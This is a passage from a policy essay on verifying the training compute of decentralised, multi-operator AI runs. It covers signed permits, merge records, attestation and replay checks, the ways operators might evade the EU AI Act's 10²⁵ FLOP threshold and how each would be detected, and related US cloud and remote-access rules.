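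| Attestation | Hash of the signed reports from A's chips |
| Resulting weights | Hash of A's weights before merging |

Whoever merges the weights signs a *merge record*. It lists the hashes of the three sets of weights that went in and the hash of the set that came out. A verifier then makes seven checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. **Permit.** The issuer's signature is valid, and the permit covers this operator, run, code and date.
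2. **Receipt.** The operator has signed the record, the record contains the permit's hash, and the issuer has signed exactly one receipt for this permit and round.
3. **Attestation.** The chips' reports contain the verifier's fresh random number, and the code they measured is the code in the permit.
4. **Starting weights.** Their hash matches the merged weights from the round before. In round 1, the weights must come from a random seed that the operators committed to, or from a model with records of its own.
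5. **Merge.** The merge record and the operators' records list the same results, and repeating the merge gives the declared weights.
6. **Total.** The compute of all three operators, added up over all rounds, stays within the permits. The verifier also compares it with the legal threshold.
7. **Replay.** A random sample of rounds gives the same weights when the verifier runs them again.

The three operators together use 1.75 × 10²² FLOP per round, so the running total passes 10²⁵ in round 572, less than five hours before the end. The permits give a much earlier warning, because their limits add up to 1.008 × 10²⁵ FLOP before any chip starts work. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should likewise estimate their compute before the main training run and, if it will cross the threshold, notify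 the Commission within two weeks.

### Five ways to defeat the record

If operator C takes part but submits no records, the visible total falls to 7.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold. The merge check exposes this, because the merge record includes C's weights but no training record accounts for them. If the organisers also leave C out of the merge record, merging only A's and B's weights won't give the declared result. A could instead claim C's work as its own, but then replays of A's rounds would fail. Every one of A's rounds would be false, so replaying a single sampled round would be enough to detect this, provided that honest replays match exactly.

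These checks miss help that comes in a form other than weights. For example, C could use its own model to write training text for A. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate such text, including text the developer discards, if the text isn't public. The shared record covers only training, so this compute would be missing from the total.

If an operator tried to use one permit for two runs, the issuer would refuse to sign a second receipt for the same permit and round. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández's gateway works in much the same way, by keeping a list of the one-time numbers it has already accepted. They note that this protection fails if an attacker takes over the gateway. If several issuers can sign receipts, they also have to compare lists. If the operator keeps the second run secret and never asks for a receipt, only a count of chips or chip-hours can reveal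 it.

The organisers might declare one run as two, with A and B's work as run 17 and C's as run 18, so that each is below the threshold. But if all three operators still merge their weights every hour, the same starting-weights hash appears under both run numbers, and a simple search finds it. The organisers could change one weight slightly to get a different hash, but then run 18 would start from weights with no recorded origin, and the check on starting weights would fail. Finding the matching hash requires one verifier to hold both sets of records or two verifiers to compare hashes. Three operators in three countries might well report to three authorities that don't compare hashes.

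The law also leaves a gap for *distillation*, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, because the Commission does not count the compute used to train the larger model. A developer could use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a private teacher model and the same amount to train its student. Neither run would cross the threshold, so even an accurate record would show two lawful runs.

**Weights merged later.** A, B and C could train separately for 24 days and average their finished models afterwards. The result would probably be poor with today's methods, but better ones may come. The Commission counts the compute behind all the weights that go into a merged model, so this one would still be at 1.008 × 10²⁵. All three training records would be true and complete. The merge would become visible only if someone offered the merged model to the public, because its hash would match no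 training record and they would have to explain where it came from. If the owners used it privately, the merge might never be discovered.

Operator A could report only half of the compute it used. This is the easiest lie to expose, because a verifier can calculate the compute from the size of the model and the number of tokens. If A also declares only half of its data, the sampled replays won't reproduce its weights. But detecting work that A left out of the record altogether would again depend on chip counts and power meters.

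European rules also allow a large error in an honest count, because the Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%. The operators could in good faith report 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for this run and stay below the threshold. For runs near the threshold, the shared record would be far more precise than the law requires.

### Who is responsible in a consortium

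If the three operators release their model in Europe, the AI Act places the duties on its "provider", meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Under the European Commission's guidelines, when a consortium has different organisations develop a model for it, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself. A website that only hosts the weights isn't the provider. The Commission adds that its guidelines aren't legally binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

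If A is the coordinator, it has to answfor the total compute, including the 60% that B and C supplied. It could face a fine for failing to notify the Commission about compute it had no way to measure. A would therefore have good reason to demand signed records from B and C, whether or not the regulator required them.

Responsibility is less clear when the operators don't work together. Suppose A and B publish a model trained with 7.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and C, an unrelated company, trains it further with 2.52 × 10²⁴. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. C used exactly that fraction. On a literal reading, C is not a provider and the published model is below the threshold, so nobody has the extra duties for a model that took 1.008 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The one-third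 rule is only indicative, and the Commission could still designate the model as a systemic risk. But operators that wanted to avoid the duties could pretend to be unrelated, and a regulator would need evidence of their contacts to show otherwise.

### Who signs when nobody is in charge

In an open network, each contributor can sign its own training records, so these records need no coordinator. Merge records are harder. If every node computes the same average, all of them can sign the same hash, and a verifier could require signatures from, for example, two-thirds of them. Some newer methods, such as Factored Gossip DiLoCo, don't require the nodes to agree exactly, so there is no common hash to sign, and the verifier would have to follow a separate chain for every node.

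Permits are harder still, because someone has to apply for them. Even a network without a coordinator needs a person to write the training program, choose the size of the model and publish the starting weights. That person could sign the plan. But a signature from an anonymous key shows only that the same unknown person signed two documents, and doesn't identify anyone a regulator could fine.

European law partly addresses this problem because it imposes duties when a model is placed on the market as well as when it is trained. If a developer has clearly ruled out the use of its model in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product there becomes the provider. Regulators could extend this reasoning to models whose makers nobody can identify, so that they would at least have a company to deal with. Publishing the weights under an open-source licence wouldn't remove the duties from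 a model that counts as a systemic risk, because the exemption for open models doesn't cover it. This approach comes too late to stop the training, and it does nothing about people who download the weights for their own use.

### Whether cloud providers must identify their customers

An operator often rents its chips, so a cloud company may know who is behind a run when nobody else does. The US Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* of January 2024 would require American cloud providers to verify who their customers are ("KYC" stands for "know your customer"). According to Lawfare, providers would collect information including names, payment details, internet addresses and the people who ultimately own the account. They would also have to report foreign customers' large training runs, with the expected compute and dates. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, and there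 appears to be no general duty of this kind as of December 2026.

A narrower duty took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced American chips in data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres must therefore check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, had long held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule instead attaches conditions to the chips.

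The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 is rated at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At half their rated speed, they would need about ten months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

The rule also addresses the splitting of work across sites. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the limit applies to the total across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as one. A Chinese company that wanted the 10,000 H100s in the example would need to rent from at least 14 separate data centres to stay below the limit at each one. It is unclear whether low-communication training would itself make those sites "linked".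 Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on how the rule adds sites together, and the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February to obtain a licence.

Congress may give this power a firmer legal basis. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). The Act would authorise the bureau to regulate remote access directly. IAPS, a Washington think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate's version defines cloud services too narrowly.

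None of these measures was designed to enforce a compute threshold. A cloud provider has to find out whether a large customer belongs to a Chinese company, but it doesn't have to ask whether an American or European customer is training one share of a larger model. The checks could still help, because a provider that knows who owns a customer can attach that identity to a training record. The pooled reporting that Seferis and Fist propose would need the same information.

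### Trade secrets

Companies may object that the shared record would expose their work to competitors. Hashes hide the code, data and weights, but the remaining fields are revealing. B and C would learn from the hourly compute figures how many chips A has, when they break down and how efficiently A uses them.

The operators can avoid most of this by sending the detailed records only to the verifier and giving one another the hashes. The Commission has a legal duty to keep trade secrets confidential. Sharif's draft also lets a developer prove that one document was in the training data without showing the others. A zero-knowledge proof of the kind Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández tested could show that a request meets a permit's conditions without revealing the request. Replays are an exception because whoever reruns a sampled round needs its weights and data, so the operators have to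 trust either that person or a sealed room. A company might let its own regulator do this, but three competitors in three countries may find it hard to agree on anyone.

### The burden on small contributors

Each record takes up a few kilobytes, and signing one takes a fraction of a second. Replays also need saved checkpoints, which take up far more space. For the example model, 576 checkpoints of 2.2 terabytes each would fill about 1.3 petabytes, or some €23,000 of hard drives at the price Cankaya and colleagues use. The smallest node that could hold the model needs 28 H100s, which cost around $840,000, so storing all the checkpoints would add only about 3% to that cost. If the verifier drew its samples every day, the node could delete older checkpoints and would need less than €1,000 of drives.

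Mixed hardware is a more serious problem. Exact replays are easy only when everyone has the same chips, and volunteers use whatever hardware they own. An open network would probably have to accept approximate replays, which could let some cheating go undetected, or admit only one type of chip, as Covenant AI came close to doing.

Regulators could spare small contributors most of the paperwork, but they would still have to count those contributors' compute, since a thousand contributions of 10²² FLOP each reach the European threshold. The merge record can cover small contributors if its signer counts every contribution and the contributors agree to occasional replays of their work.

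### Power for whoever issues permits

A body that can refuse permits can decide who builds advanced AI. It might favour large companies, punish critics or simply take too long. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández raise a related problem with their own system, where a valid proof shows only that a request satisfies the policy as written. If the policy is wrong or unfair, the cryptography will still enforce it.

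The record doesn't need a central issuer, though. In Fenoglio and Treleaven's design, each organisation is the source of authority over its own machines and data, and no outside body has to approve a project. A, B and C could sign permits for one another, and the regulator would only receive copies. This fits well with the EU AI Act, which requires developers to notify the Commission but not to ask its permission. Several members could jointly keep the log that issues the receipts, so that none of them could delay the others.

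A treaty that bans some training runs requires someone to decide which runs are lawful. The best available protection against arbitrary decisions about individual runs is to publish the conditions and make the checks mechanical, so that applicants who meet the conditions can prove it and any refusal is easy to see. The governments that write the conditions still keep most of the power.

### The case for leaving open networks alone

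Some people would object to verifying decentralised training at all. Kryś and colleagues report the argument that cheap, collectively owned models could protect individuals and countries from depending on a few AI companies. Decentralised training could also use private data, such as conversations or recordings from cars, that the owners would never give to a developer. Because the data stay where they are, organisations in different countries could work together without sending records across a border. Many of the people a network was meant for would stay away if joining required a verified identity and approved hardware.

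The argument about private data is compatible with the shared record, which needs only hashes of the data and, for a few sampled rounds, a check that the hospital or company holding the data could host. The argument about power is harder to reconcile with the record, because an open network's main attraction is that anyone can take part without approval. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall. They recommend comparing its risks with existing ones, such as those from models whose weights anyone can download.

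Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and governments could reasonably leave runs of that size alone for now. But nobody can create authority and execution records after a run, because the commitments have to come before the checks. If a network passed 10²⁵ FLOP without keeping records, its operators could never prove how they reached that total. A sensible compromise would be to ask for records from about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than any open network has yet used and would give operators time to prepare before the legal duties begin.

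### Why a network would join

The threat of fines gives a coordinator with an office and a bank account a reason to keep records, but it has little effect on an anonymous network. Such a network might still keep records if it wants customers. A European company that uses a model in its products needs technical documentation from the model's provider, and if the developer has excluded the European market, the company risks becoming the provider itself. It would therefore have good reason to choose a model with a complete record over a similar one without.

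Access to chips is another incentive. Data centres must now check who owns customers that want large amounts of computing power, and they will find it easier to serve a network that can show who its members are. Regulators could strengthen the incentive by accepting a complete record as proof that a developer has estimated its compute properly, so the developer would not have to defend its figures later.

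The most practical incentive may be payment. Covenant AI already scores every contribution before paying for it, and a network like this could refuse to pay for work that arrives without a signed record. Honest contributors would also gain, because the replays that reassure a regulator would catch people who claim rewards for work they haven't done. These benefits would not sway a group that wants to hide its training, and finding such a group still depends on chip registers, informants and inspectors.
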